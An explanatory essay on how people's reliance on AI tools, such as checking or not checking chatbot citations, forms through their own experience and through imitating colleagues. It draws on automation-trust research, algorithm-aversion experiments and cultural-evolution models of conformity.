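# How reliance on AI spreads through imitation

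## Trust, reliance and learning from others

People who use an AI system must decide which answers to accept, which to check, and when to do the work without it. They base these decisions partly on their own results with the system and partly on what they see other people do. Habits copied from others can spread through a workplace or profession even if they don't suit the system being used. Several fields have studied parts of this process. Engineers have examined how operators use automation, psychologists and economists have examined how people take advice from machines, and biologists and anthropologists have examined how learned behaviour spreads through a group.

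Suppose a new analyst at a consulting firm spends her first week watching colleagues ask a chatbot for background on a market and paste the answer into client reports without checking the citations. Nobody has told her whether to do the same. Her first report is due on Friday, and the chatbot has given her four good paragraphs with eleven citations. She has to decide whether to look up all eleven, which would take about half an hour.

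*PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop* (Constantin, 2026) reports that PwC published four Middle East reports with fake footnotes and made-up sources. The web address in one footnote still carried a ChatGPT tag. The research group GPTZero flagged the errors, and the Financial Times verified them. The other three "Big Four" accounting and consulting firms had already had similar problems. Deloitte had cited several fake studies under real researchers' names in a healthcare report for a Canadian province, according to *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025). *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* (Cawley, 2026) reports that Accenture was accused in November 2026 of publishing as many as 15 fictitious citations and case studies. These stories are evidence that checking failed, but they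 don't explain why or establish whether the writers had learned from colleagues to rely on AI in this way.

### What people expect and what they do

The analyst's trust in the chatbot is her expectation that it will perform well. She relies on the chatbot when she acts on its output, whatever she believes about it. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See reviewed research on autopilots, industrial controllers and similar machines. They proposed that beliefs about a machine shape trust, which is an attitude, and that trust shapes an intention. The intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow, but often they don't. An operator may trust a machine but lack the time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

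People may also rely on AI without trusting it, and in office work this is probably a more important problem than trusting it without using it. An analyst who doubts the citations but has an hour left may paste them anyway. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists saving time and reducing workload among the reasons besides trust that people rely on a system. A review, *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), found research showing both mismatches. Some people say they trust an AI system but do not use it. In one cross-cultural study, people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet revised their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either.

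Large surveys of programmers show the same gap between trust and reliance. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* covers a 2025 survey in which 84% of developers used AI tools or planned to, and 46% did not trust the tools' accuracy. If both figures describe the same respondents, at least 30% of them used or planned to use AI tools without trusting their accuracy. Answers to the trust question would therefore have been a poor guide to reliance.

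Use of AI also differs from unchecked use, which means accepting an AI answer without testing it against another source or one's own work. Two analysts can ask the chatbot the same number of questions a day while one of them opens every footnote and the other opens none. Many programmers at least describe themselves as the first sort. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48% of the 14,304 people who answered the question on trust said they trust AI output when they can easily verify it, and only 6.6% said they trust it for many tasks including important work decisions. (Stack Overflow adds up every answer that expresses some trust, gets 87%, and calls this a huge increase from 31% the year before. The two surveys offered different answers to choose from, so the comparison means little.)

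Office workers in general report less care. CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Slop Survey* (2026) reports a Resume Now poll of more than 1,000 employed US adults, in which 35% said they rarely or only occasionally review AI output before using it. The figure is self-reported, and Resume Now has a commercial interest because it sells an AI résumé builder. A bigger problem is that the poll combines every kind of AI output. An unread footnote in a client report counts the same as an unread draft of a lunch invitation, though not reviewing the invitation seems harmless.

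### When an answer deserves checking

Calibrated reliance means relying on a system for tasks it does well enough given the stakes, and checking its output or avoiding it for other tasks. People overrely on a system when they accept output they should have checked or rejected, and underrely on it when they refuse or ignore output that would have helped.

"Well enough for the stakes" has a simple arithmetic behind it. Let *p* be the share of answers that contain an error, *L* the cost of an error that gets through, and *c* the cost of a check. If a check catches every error, it pays for itself when

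*p* × *L* > *c*.

The table applies this to three jobs the analyst might give the same chatbot. The numbers are made up for illustration, with effort and losses both measured in working time.

| Task | Answers with an error | Cost of an uncaught error | Expected loss without a check | Cost of a check | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of an internal meeting | 5% | 20 minutes | 1 minute | 10 minutes | Accept |
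| Market estimate for an internal note | 30% | 60 minutes | 18 minutes | 10 minutes | Check |
| Citations in a client report | 5% | 40 hours | 120 minutes | 30 minutes | Check |

The chatbot makes errors at the same rate in the summary and the citations, but only the citations need checking, because a wrong citation does 120 times as much harm. The market estimate has low stakes but still deserves a check, because the chatbot is bad at it. The decision to check therefore depends on both how often the chatbot is wrong and how much an error matters.

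Dividing *c* by *L* gives the error rate at which a check breaks even, which is 1.25% for the citations. If the check catches only half the errors, the break-even rate doubles. A habit of checking can stop being worthwhile when the system changes. If a new version of the chatbot gets its citations wrong only 1% of the time, the expected loss falls to 24 minutes, which is less than the half hour that checking takes.

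The analyst knows that checking takes half an hour, but she has to guess the error rate and how much time an error would waste. The half hour is her own, while most of the 40 hours lost to an error would fall on the firm, so checking may be worthwhile for the firm but not for her.

Much of the experimental literature uses a stricter standard, which judges reliance answer by answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured whether people rely on AI advice appropriately, and starts from a definition that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. By this standard, anyone who accepts a meeting summary that turns out to be wrong has overrelied, even if accepting it was sensible by the test of costs. Experimenters can apply the standard because they know the right answers in advance. Hardly anyone in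 an office does, so although the standard is useful for scoring, it isn't much use as a guide to conduct, since people could meet it only by already knowing which answers are wrong.

On either standard, how often people use or accept AI output does not show whether they are calibrated. Irlenbusch (2026) argues in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, that behaviour has to be compared with evidence of how trustworthy the system is. The 35% who seldom review AI output could be careless, or they could mostly be using it for low-stakes tasks such as writing lunch invitations.

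Ideally, people would rely on AI differently for different tasks, which Lee and See call functional specificity when it concerns trust. There are signs of this among programmers. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI use it to generate code in areas they know and 61% to find bugs, but only 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. Programmers can best spot mistakes in familiar code, and mistakes do the most harm in live systems. However, company rules may explain some of the pattern.

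### Trying it out, or watching someone else

One way for the analyst to find out the error rate is individual learning, which is learning about a system from one's own trials and their results. She could check everything for a while and count the errors. At an error rate of 5%, she would have to check 20 sets of citations, on average, to find the first bad one, which would take ten hours at half an hour per set. Even 20 clean sets wouldn't tell her much, because a chatbot with a 5% error rate produces a run like that 36% of the time, and one with a 1% error rate does so 82% of the time. Those two rates fall on opposite sides of the break-even point for citations.

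The other way is social learning, or learning from what other people do, say or achieve. Imitation is copying the behaviour itself. Learners do not need to be present when others act. A newcomer can learn what a normal report looks like from a finished one on the shared drive, and Lee and See's diagram of how people come to trust a machine includes reputation and gossip as inputs.

Copying spares a newcomer from running her own trials, and the people she copies may know more than she does. Her colleagues have produced hundreds of reports between them, while she has yet to produce one. People also tend to drop what has gone badly for them, so the behaviour she sees in the office already leaves out some of what failed.

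Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2010), in *Why Copy Others?*, tested the value of copying with a computer tournament. Entrants submitted strategies that specified when to copy and when to learn by trial and error in a complex environment. According to the abstract, strategies that relied heavily on copying did well, whereas most theory at the time had predicted that some mixture of the two would emerge. The tournament used simulated agents, so it doesn't measure how often people copy. But the result undercuts the idea that people copy because they can't be bothered to think.

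Copying others filters out bad choices only if the people being copied have found out how their own choices turned out. Someone who cooks from a bad recipe knows by dinner time, but a colleague who pastes in a citation invented by an AI may hear about it a year later, or never. If he has been pasting AI citations for months without trouble, he has learned only that nobody has complained, and an analyst who copies him becomes as confident as he is with no better grounds.

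### From one person's choice to a group's habit

Cultural evolution is the study of how learned behaviour changes in frequency over time. Researchers in the field treat culture as information that people acquire from one another and that can affect what they do. They describe how it changes using three ideas from biology: variation, transmission and selection. In the analyst's office, habits vary, since some people check citations and others don't. Newcomers transmit these habits by watching and copying their colleagues. Selection occurs because some habits are more likely to be copied than others, perhaps because they are useful, or just because they are popular. "Evolution" here does not imply improvement, since a habit can spread by saving time this week even if it does damage next year.

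The field's central interest is how individuals' rules for copying others affect the group. In a review of social learning research, Rendell and co-authors (2010) stress that rules about whom and when to copy profoundly affect cultural change on larger scales. For instance, some people copy the majority, while others copy people they respect or who seem successful. The same office can develop different habits of AI use depending on which rule prevails.

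Researchers in this field have recently begun to study AI itself. Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, in *Machine culture* (2023), argue that intelligent machines are changing variation, transmission and selection all at once: generative systems produce new ideas and artefacts, chatbots pass on knowledge, and recommender systems alter what people learn and from whom. They define machine culture as culture that machines mediate or generate. The analyst's problem is related, but what spreads in her office is a human habit of delegating to a machine, and it passes from person to person. Han, Leibo and colleagues, in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), list the evolution of such habits among the questions that still need research.

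A toy calculation shows how imitation can lead a group to an outcome that none of its members would have chosen. Suppose a firm has 100 analysts, of whom 60 check their citations. Each year 20 analysts, selected at random, leave, and each newcomer copies one colleague at random. If everyone can see who checks, the number of checkers stays at 60 on average. Now suppose that half of the checkers work out of sight, so newcomers assume they don't check. The number of checkers then falls by a tenth each year, to 54, then to about 49, and after ten years to about 21. This happens even though no analyst ever gives up checking and all of them might prefer to work at a firm where people check. The newcomers copy what they can see, which is reasonable for someone in their first week.

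Surveys have mostly measured hidden use of AI, so they offer little evidence on whether checking is hidden to this degree in real offices. Euronews (2025) reported that 57% of employees in one survey had concealed their use of AI at work. *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a 2026 poll of 2,037 working US adults for the software company WalkMe, in which 32.5% admitted passing off AI-generated work as their own, down from 48.7% a year earlier. Hidden use has the opposite effect to hidden checking, since it makes AI look rarer than it is, but in both cases newcomers are copying from a distorted sample.

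The toy firm also lacks anything that might correct its habits, such as an angry client or a newcomer who opens a footnote out of curiosity. Once we add such forces, we have to ask separately what raises or lowers average reliance in a population of AI users and what keeps reliance tied to how good the systems are. Suppose two offices each check half of what the chatbot gives them. One checks the citations but accepts the meeting summaries unchecked, and the other does the reverse. A survey of average reliance would find no difference. An account of imitation has to explain how an office comes to check citations rather than summaries, or the reverse, and what happens to its habits when the chatbot's error rate changes.

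## What users learn about an AI system from their own experience

The analyst could ignore her colleagues and find out for herself how good the chatbot is. She learns from an answer only if she acts on it, it turns out right or wrong, she notices which, and she changes what she expects of the next one. Her new expectation affects how often she uses the chatbot and how carefully she checks it, and so how much evidence she gets in future.

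Suppose a user believes that 2% of a chatbot's answers contain an error, and holds this belief about as firmly as if she had checked 50 answers and found one bad. If the next answer she checks has an error, her estimate becomes 2 in 51, or 3.9%. If the answer is fine, her estimate becomes 1 in 51, which is still about 2%. The bad answer moves her estimate almost 50 times as far as the good one. Someone who expects few errors learns little from a good answer, so this difference isn't a bias. When trust is high, it should therefore rise slowly with good answers and drop sharply after an error.

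An answer that she doesn't check should not change her estimate of the error rate, but she may mistakenly count it as a success because nothing bad happened. After counting 100 unchecked answers this way, she would put the error rate at 1 in 150, or 0.7%, even though she had learned nothing about the chatbot from them.

### Errors that nobody notices

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much users learn when nobody tells them which answers were wrong. Students answered 30 reasoning questions, many of them about physics, and then discussed five of these with a chatbot. The researchers instructed the chatbot to argue for the right answer in all of the first four conversations with some students, and for the wrong answer in all four with others. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed with the student,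 and the researchers recorded whether the student switched to its answer.

In the first experiment, students learned the correct answer after every conversation. The chatbot persuaded 95% of the students it had helped and 61% of those it had misled. In the second experiment, students never learned the correct answers, and the figures were 90% and 89%. A third experiment assigned feedback at random and made the test harder by requiring the chatbot to talk students out of the correct answer they felt surest of. With feedback, it succeeded with 67% of the students it had helped and 21% of those it had misled. Without feedback, it succeeded with 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

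The students without feedback resisted many of the chatbot's false arguments. During the first four conversations of the third experiment, the chatbot won 81% of its disagreements with them when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Yet they were no warier of it by the fifth conversation. In the second experiment, students rated the misleading chatbot as wrong more often than the helpful one but followed it just as readily. Doubting a chatbot's answers apparently isn't enough to make people rely on it less if nothing confirms their doubts.

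The study's chatbot was wrong every time, unlike any commercial chatbot, and participants had only five short conversations. Both features should have made learning from feedback look easier than it is, or at least no harder, because a chatbot with a 5% error rate gives its users far fewer mistakes to learn from. Most office work is also more like the version of the study without feedback. Jones and colleagues point out that people usually ask chatbots about things they don't already know, that results may arrive late, and that a failed job application or business decision has many possible causes.

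### How many checks it takes

Even a user who checks her answers may need a great many of them. Suppose the analyst believes the error rate is 2% and it is really 5%. She wants a rule for deciding that the chatbot is worse than she thought. The rule should raise a false alarm no more than 5% of the time if the rate really is 2%, and it should catch the problem 80% of the time if the rate is 5%. The standard approximation for the number of checked answers she needs is

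*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.84 × √(0.05 × 0.95)) ÷ (0.05 − 0.02)]² ≈ 190.

In 190 checks, a user would expect about four errors if the error rate is 2% and nine or ten if it is 5%. With many fewer checks, either result could too easily be due to luck.

If she checks one answer in ten, she needs about 1,900 uses, which is 190 working days at ten questions a day. For citations in client reports, she needs about 36 years if she writes one report a week and checks the citations in every tenth one. The firm will presumably replace the chatbot before then.

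Imperfect checks make an AI system's error rate even harder to judge. If a user guesses that the rate is 2% when it is really 5%, and she catches only half of the errors without realising it, the rate will look like 2.5% and she will conclude that her guess was about right.

Large errors of judgement are much easier to correct. If the true rate were 30%, as in the made-up example of market estimates, about ten checks would show that 2% was wrong. So users can quickly learn from experience that a chatbot is bad at something, but they take longer to tell a good chatbot from a very good one. That distinction matters most when the stakes are high, as they are for client citations.

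### What people make of a visible mistake

When users see an error, they may conclude too much from it. The best-known evidence, *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), predates today's chatbots. Across its five studies, 2,367 participants forecast either how well MBA students had done or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts, and people's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's for the students and 90–97% larger for the states.

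In four of the studies, the researchers varied whether participants first saw the model's forecasts next to the true results. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's next forecasts or on a person's (their own, in most of the studies). Those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose the model. Across all five studies, the 741 people who saw both the model and a person make forecasts were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them had seen it do better. In the first study, average confidence in the model was about 3.0 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.5 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own mistakes had no clear effect on people's confidence in themselves.

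Dietvorst and colleagues called this pattern algorithm aversion, though their data don't show a general dislike of algorithms. Participants who had not seen the model perform had more confidence in it than in the human forecaster. Other researchers have found algorithm appreciation, in which people give more weight to advice from an algorithm than from a person. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), an article on reliance on AI, credits the term to Logg and co-authors. It also describes later work by Dietvorst's group in which people overcame their aversion when they could modify the algorithm's advice. The group's 2015 studies had offered only an all-or-nothing choice, which chatbot users seldom face. Irlenbusch treats aversion and appreciation as dependent on the setting, which seems right, since a single experiment can show appreciation before people see the algorithm make a mistake and aversion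 afterward.

People start out with a good deal of trust in chatbots. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, GPT-5 persuaded people in 83% of conversations, and human advisers did so in 65%. In the final disagreements, GPT-5 persuaded people 90% of the time if it had been right in all four earlier conversations, but 55% of the time if it had been right in half of them. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. People may think past accuracy predicts future accuracy better for a machine than for a person, which would help to explain both the high trust in a chatbot that has done well and the sharp drop in trust when one has made mistakes.

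The harsh response also seems to come mostly at the start. In *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use* (Chacon, Kausel and Reyes, 2022), 401 people made financial predictions over 18 days with advice from an algorithm or a person. When the advice was inaccurate, people used it less if it came from an algorithm. This penalty was strong at first and then tended to fade. The researchers describe advice-taking as stabilizing after a large early change, so the result doesn't show that people forgave the algorithm. It does suggest that the first few days with a tool affect how much people rely on it more than later days do.

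### Judging a machine as if it were a person

Users also have to judge from an error on one task how well an AI system will do on others. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) argues that people make this judgment as they would about a human. If a person fails an easy sum, we doubt that they can do a hard one. This inference can be badly wrong for AI. On 414 school mathematics problems, ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% right, against 67% for the average person, and whether it solved a problem was unrelated to how hard people found it.

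Participants nevertheless expected ChatGPT to solve about 90% of the problems people found easiest and 65% of those they found hardest. They lowered their expectations more after seeing it fail a problem that was easy for people, and raised them more after seeing it solve a hard one.

Repeated feedback helps only some users learn when to rely on an AI. In another experiment, 117 participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to an AI or a human, and learned after each one whether their choice had succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard problems. When the AI had a name and a chatty, human-like presentation, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for every problem, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a neutral "black box". The share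 who found the best policy was 55% with the human-like presentation and 73% with the neutral one.

These participants had quick, accurate feedback, which is more than most office workers get. But they saw results only for the option they had picked. Someone who kept giving easy problems to the AI saw it succeed two times out of three and never saw that a human would have done better. Participants may also have assumed that an AI that beat people at hard problems must beat them at easy ones. This makes reliance poorly calibrated, because a good result on one task leads people to trust the system on tasks where it is worse.

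In a field experiment by the same researchers, parents were less likely to choose a chatbot after seeing it make strange mistakes than after seeing it make understandable ones. The researchers showed 905 current or expecting parents some useless answers from a parenting chatbot called Dewey. Some parents saw mistakes that a person might have made, such as advice on where to install a car seat in reply to a question about which brand to buy. Others saw stranger mistakes, comparable to answering the same question with advice on baby food. Parents had rated both kinds of answer equally useless, but 49% of those who saw the understandable mistakes then chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the strange ones. Only 3.3% and 1.3%, respectively, went on to use Dewey, so the evidence for an effect on actual use comes from very few people.

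ChatGPT 3.5 is now a very old model, and its particular strengths and weaknesses no longer matter much. But people probably still judge AI by human standards, so they may lose too little trust in a chatbot after a mistake that looks sensible and too much after one that looks absurd.

### Users who stop and never find out

A user who gives up on a tool gets no further evidence about it. In 2001, Denrell and March called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove once and then won't sit on a cold one either. Continued use can reveal that a user has overrated a tool, but a user who underrates it avoids it and stays wrong.

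Suppose 100 people each check their first ten answers from a chatbot with a 5% error rate, and anyone who finds two or more errors gives up. About nine people will give up, believing on average that the chatbot is wrong 21% of the time. If the other 91 keep using and checking it until they learn the true rate, the group's average estimate settles at about 6.4%, which is too high even though everyone based their estimate on what they saw.

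*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) extends the theory to people who use something less after a bad impression but don't quit altogether. A user who cuts back from ten questions a day to one still gets evidence, but she takes ten times as long to correct a bad impression as she would have taken to correct a good one. The paper also lists evidence for the effect outside AI, including research that uses it to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are.

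Ma, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Adopt Generative AI*, looked for something similar among ChatGPT users. They had browsing records for 1,344 people in the United States who used ChatGPT at least twice in the six months after its release. They fitted a model in which a user chooses between ChatGPT and a search engine for each query, according to how useful she expects them to be. Each time she uses ChatGPT, she gets a noisy signal of how useful it really is and combines it with what she believed before. She learns more slowly when the signals are noisier.

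The researchers then used the fitted model to simulate different users over time. Some had a few bad experiences early on, went back to the search engine and never got the evidence that would have changed their minds. Ma and colleagues call this a belief trap. They counted a user as trapped if, after a year, her chance of choosing ChatGPT was less than 1% of what it would have been had she known its true usefulness. Slow learners fell into the trap much more often than fast learners, even when the researchers made ChatGPT equally useful to both. Between 200 and 400 early uses, or less than 25 days of ordinary searching, lowered the slow learners' risk to about that of the fast learners. Reading news about ChatGPT at the usual rate would have taken two to four years to do the same.

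Although the browsing records are real, the trap appears only in the simulation. Nobody observed these people for a year or asked those who stopped using ChatGPT what they believed. The model also assumes that users' experiences are accurate on average, so anyone who keeps using ChatGPT eventually learns how useful it is. This excludes users who never notice the errors. The model can therefore produce lasting underreliance but not lasting overreliance, so its results are not evidence that overreliance is rare. It also omits colleagues who might persuade someone to try again.

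If the remaining users in the example of the 100 people stop checking after their first ten answers, about 60 of them will go on believing that the chatbot makes no errors, because they found none. Another 31 or so found one error and will go on believing that it is wrong 10% of the time. The average belief across all 100 people is 5%, which is exactly right, although none of them holds that belief. Among the people still using the chatbot, the average is only 3.4%, because the people with the highest estimates have left. As a group, the remaining users therefore trust the chatbot too much.

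### Trust over weeks of real use

There is little research on how trust changes as people use AI for their own work. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) notes that most studies of trust in language models use set tasks or controlled settings, and that researchers still know little about how users adjust after seeing false output in everyday use.

In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025) followed 71 students in a university software course as they learned to use GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant. After an 80-minute class with demonstrations and a short exercise, 49% of the students said their trust had risen and 17% said it had fallen. They then spent ten days using Copilot to add a feature to a program of about 23,500 lines. After that, 39% said their trust had risen further or recovered,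 and 37% said it had fallen.

Average trust barely reflected this split. Agreement with the statement "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" went from 2.96 out of 5 before the class to 3.08 after it and 3.15 after the project. Among students whose trust rose during the project, 57% mentioned correct code, and among those whose trust fell, 54% mentioned incorrect code. They had all worked on the same feature with the same tool. Some probably had better luck or wrote better prompts, and some had expected more to begin with. The study didn't measure how well each student's trust matched Copilot's actual reliability, so we don't know whether the students became better calibrated or just further apart.

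*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports a three-wave survey in which people came to see AI as more reliable, while their views on whether using it was acceptable varied with the setting. The waves had only 21, 36 and 23 respondents, so this is weak evidence at best, and a change in who answered could explain some of the trend.

### Which mistakes last

People's own experience with an AI system can leave them trusting it too little or too much. One or two bad answers early on can be enough to make people stop using it, and they tend to underrate it until something brings them back. Those who keep using it but rarely check its answers tend to overrate it, and at realistic error rates they may need thousands of uses to discover this. For the unchecked citations in the analyst's office, overreliance is more likely. Most research on algorithm aversion showed participants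 the true results immediately, so it is a poor guide to what happens when nobody checks.

Users learn well from experience when results arrive quickly, they can tell that the AI caused them, and a bad result doesn't make them stop using it. Writing code often meets these conditions, because a programmer notices at once when a program crashes. But a security flaw doesn't stop a program from running, so she can use an AI assistant every day for a year and have no reason to doubt that her code is secure. Shah and colleagues cite an experiment by Perry and others in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more confident that it was secure.

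## Copying what most people do

When the analyst can't learn from her own experience whether citations need checking, she can still see what her colleagues do. Say she has watched ten colleagues, and six paste citations unchecked. If she copies one of the ten at random, she has a 60% chance of skipping the check too. As in the toy firm with 100 analysts, random copying leaves the share unchanged on average. Most newcomers end up doing what the majority does, but only because it has more people to copy.

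Conformist transmission is a stronger effect, in which people copy the majority behaviour with a probability greater than its share of the population. A conformist who sees 60% of her colleagues skip the check is more than 60% likely to skip it herself. Researchers have also used "conformity" more loosely, for instance to mean going along with others against one's own knowledge. Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2016) insist on the narrow definition in *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures*, because people who copy at random also mostly do what the majority does.

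### How a majority grows

The standard formula comes from Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), one of the founding books of the field:

*p*′ = *p* + *D* × *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1)

Here *p* is the share of people who follow a practice, and *p*′ is the share after everyone has copied once. *D* is the strength of conformity, which ranges from 0 (random copying) to 1. The last factor, 2*p* − 1, is positive when more than half the group follow the practice and negative when fewer do, so majorities grow and minorities shrink. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when the group is evenly split and falls to zero when everybody does the same thing, since nobody is left to change.

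Boyd and Richerson derived the formula by assuming that each learner looks at three people. If all three do the same thing, so does she. If two of the three skip the check, a learner who copies one of them at random skips it with probability 2/3, and a conformist skips it with probability 2/3 + *D*/3. At *D* = 1, the conformist always follows the majority. Averaging these probabilities over all possible trios gives the formula.

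With *D* = 0.5, a practice that 60% of people follow gains 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.024 in one round of copying and rises to 62.4%. A practice at 40% loses the same amount and falls to 37.6%. After ten rounds, the first would be at 97% and the second at 3%.

The length of a round matters as much as *D*. In the toy firm, where only each year's 20 newcomers copy, a 60% majority would take almost 40 years to grow to 90%. If all the analysts checked what their colleagues were doing and reconsidered once a month, it would take eight months.

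Two offices with the same chatbot can therefore end up with opposite habits. If 60% of analysts in one office and 40% in the other paste citations without checking them, conformity will make unchecked use nearly universal in the first and rare in the second. The formula doesn't include the chatbot's error rate. Conformity stops a few careless newcomers from changing the habit in an office where most people check, but it also preserves unchecked use where most people don't.

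Copying the majority also holds back a better practice that starts out rare. At *D* = 0.5, if 5% of analysts use a new way of checking, only 2.9% would use it after one round. To spread, it would have to attract people on its merits. If that attraction adds *s* × *p*(1 − *p*) to the formula, the practice grows only when *s* is greater than *D*(1 − 2*p*). So *s* must exceed 0.45 when 5% of analysts use the practice, but only 0.1 when 40% do.

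Conformity also makes it more damaging when newcomers can't see others checking. When newcomers to the toy firm could see only 30% of analysts checking, random copying led 30% of the newcomers to check. With conformity at *D* = 0.5, only about 26% would.

The most common practice doesn't need a majority to take over. *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity* (2022) models groups with more than two options. If one option starts out as the most common and everyone is a conformist, the whole group ends up adopting it. For example, 35% of people in an office might accept AI answers unchecked, while the rest are split fairly evenly between reading the sources, asking a second chatbot and asking a colleague. Unchecked use could take over, even though most people started out checking in some way.

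### When the majority is worth following

A majority is good evidence if its members decided independently and each was more likely to be right than wrong. If each colleague had a 60% chance of picking the better practice, a majority of three is right 64.8% of the time, and a majority of 11 about 75%. If each had only a 40% chance, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, so copying one colleague at random works better.

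*The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences* (Henrich and Boyd, 1998) uses this kind of reasoning to model when natural selection would favour conformist learners. *The when and who of social learning and conformist transmission* (Muthukrishna, Morgan and Henrich, 2016) summarises the predictions of this and related models. The models predict that people learn more from others when learning for themselves is difficult or takes a lot of time or effort, when the majority is large, and when the environment is stable. They predict that conformity in particular is stronger when there are many options, and when people often make mistakes in copying, because mistakes are unlikely to produce a large majority.

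Checking citations takes effort, so the analyst has good reason to look at what her colleagues do. Conditions may not be stable, though, since her firm may replace the chatbot every few months. She should also ask whether her colleagues do the same work as she does. According to *The Evolution of Facultative Conformity Based on Similarity* (Efferson, Lalive and colleagues, 2016), conformity benefits a learner when the same behaviour is best for her and for the people she copies, and harms her otherwise. If most of the analyst's colleagues write internal notes, where a wrong citation does little harm, their habits are a poor guide for her client reports.

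Theorists don't agree on how widely evolution should favour conformity. Morgan, Rendell and colleagues (2011) note in *The evolutionary basis of human social learning* that conformity evolves under a broad range of conditions in some models, while in others selection works against it because it gets in the way of accumulating improvements.

### Students, shapes and lines

Morgan and colleagues also ran four experiments with 255 people, nearly all students at the University of St Andrews. In one, 57 participants judged whether two pictures showed the same shape from different angles and rated their confidence. The researchers then showed them the supposed answers of 4 to 12 other people and let them change their own answers.

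Conformity should produce an S-shaped curve, in which small minorities sway people less than their share would suggest and large majorities sway them more. Morgan and colleagues found that curve only when participants had low confidence and saw many other answers. Even then, only majorities well above 50% had a disproportionate effect, because participants gave extra weight to their own judgement, which shifted the whole curve. Participants were still sensible about when to copy, because those with low confidence were more likely to be wrong.

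Experiments that offer only two options may understate how strong conformity can be. In an experiment by Muthukrishna and colleagues, 74 participants judged which of two to six lines was longest, saw what the others in their group had picked, and chose again. They changed a little over 10% of their answers when there were two lines and almost 30% when there were six. With two lines, an estimated 75% of the others had to pick a line before a participant had an even chance of choosing it. The estimate fell to 50% with four lines and 35% with six.

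Muthukrishna and colleagues classed 97% of participants in this experiment as conformist to some degree. That figure is uncertain because it rests on no more than ten choices per person and depends on how steeply each person's response rose with the size of the majority. The researchers also assumed, when fitting the curves, that everyone's tipping point was at chance level, which is 50% for two lines, although their own pooled data put it at 75%. They estimated that someone who saw 80% of the others pick one of two lines had a 59% chance of choosing it, compared with 80% for a random copier. This estimate leaves out people who had already picked the popular line and kept to it, so it understates how many ended up choosing that line. With six lines, the estimated chance was 99.95%, well above the 80% expected from random copying.

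In a second experiment, participants changed their own answers 11% of the time when they knew that 40% of the answers on the screen might be random, compared with about 16% when all the answers were real. Raising the value of a question from 10 cents to $2 made no clear difference to how often they switched. If office workers behave similarly, they may copy colleagues about as readily on an important client report as on a meeting summary.

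### Crowds that get stuck

Toyokawa, Whalen and Laland (2019) tested whether copying can trap a group in a poor choice. They recruited 699 people online to play one of three slot machines in each of 70 rounds, either alone or in groups of up to 27. One machine paid better than the other two. Players saw their own winnings and how many people in their group had chosen each machine. In round 41, without warning, one of the two poor machines became the best.

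When the difference between the machines was moderately hard to detect, groups did better than lone players for most of the first 40 rounds. Just after the change, groups did worse than lone players, and larger groups were more likely to stay with the outdated machine. This result comes from only about 100 people playing in groups. When the machines were easy to tell apart, large groups adapted better than small ones, and when they were very hard to tell apart, group size made little difference.

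The researchers explained these results with a model in which each choice mixes a player's own experience with the group's choices. The group's choices had an average weight of about 0.3 in the decision. A separate exponent measures conformity. At an exponent of 1, players copy each option in proportion to how many people chose it. The exponent averaged about 3 in the moderately hard game, so if six of ten people chose one machine and four chose another, the social part of the decision favoured the first by 6³ to 4³, or 77% to 23%.

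The table uses those values to show the chance that the analyst skips the check, assuming that her own experience favours neither checking nor skipping.

| Colleagues who skip the check | Random copying | Conformist copying, *D* = 0.5 | Own experience mixed with a weight of 0.3 on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 20% | 15% | 35% |
| 4 of 10 | 40% | 38% | 42% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 62% | 58% |
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 85% | 65% |

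With the mixed rule, the analyst follows the majority less often than a random copier does, even though her response to her colleagues is strongly conformist. If everyone chose like this, a 60% majority would shrink to 58% in the next round and keep falling towards 50%. The slot-machine groups presumably got stuck anyway because the players' own experience also supported the majority's choice. The old machine still paid as well as before, and few people were trying the one that had improved.

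In simulations by Toyokawa and colleagues, raising the weight on others' choices to 0.9 while keeping the exponent at 3 made groups settle on good or bad machines almost at random. Nothing that extreme happened among the real players. About 70% of those in groups tended to follow the majority. The rest avoided it or chose roughly at random, which probably helped their groups discover better options.

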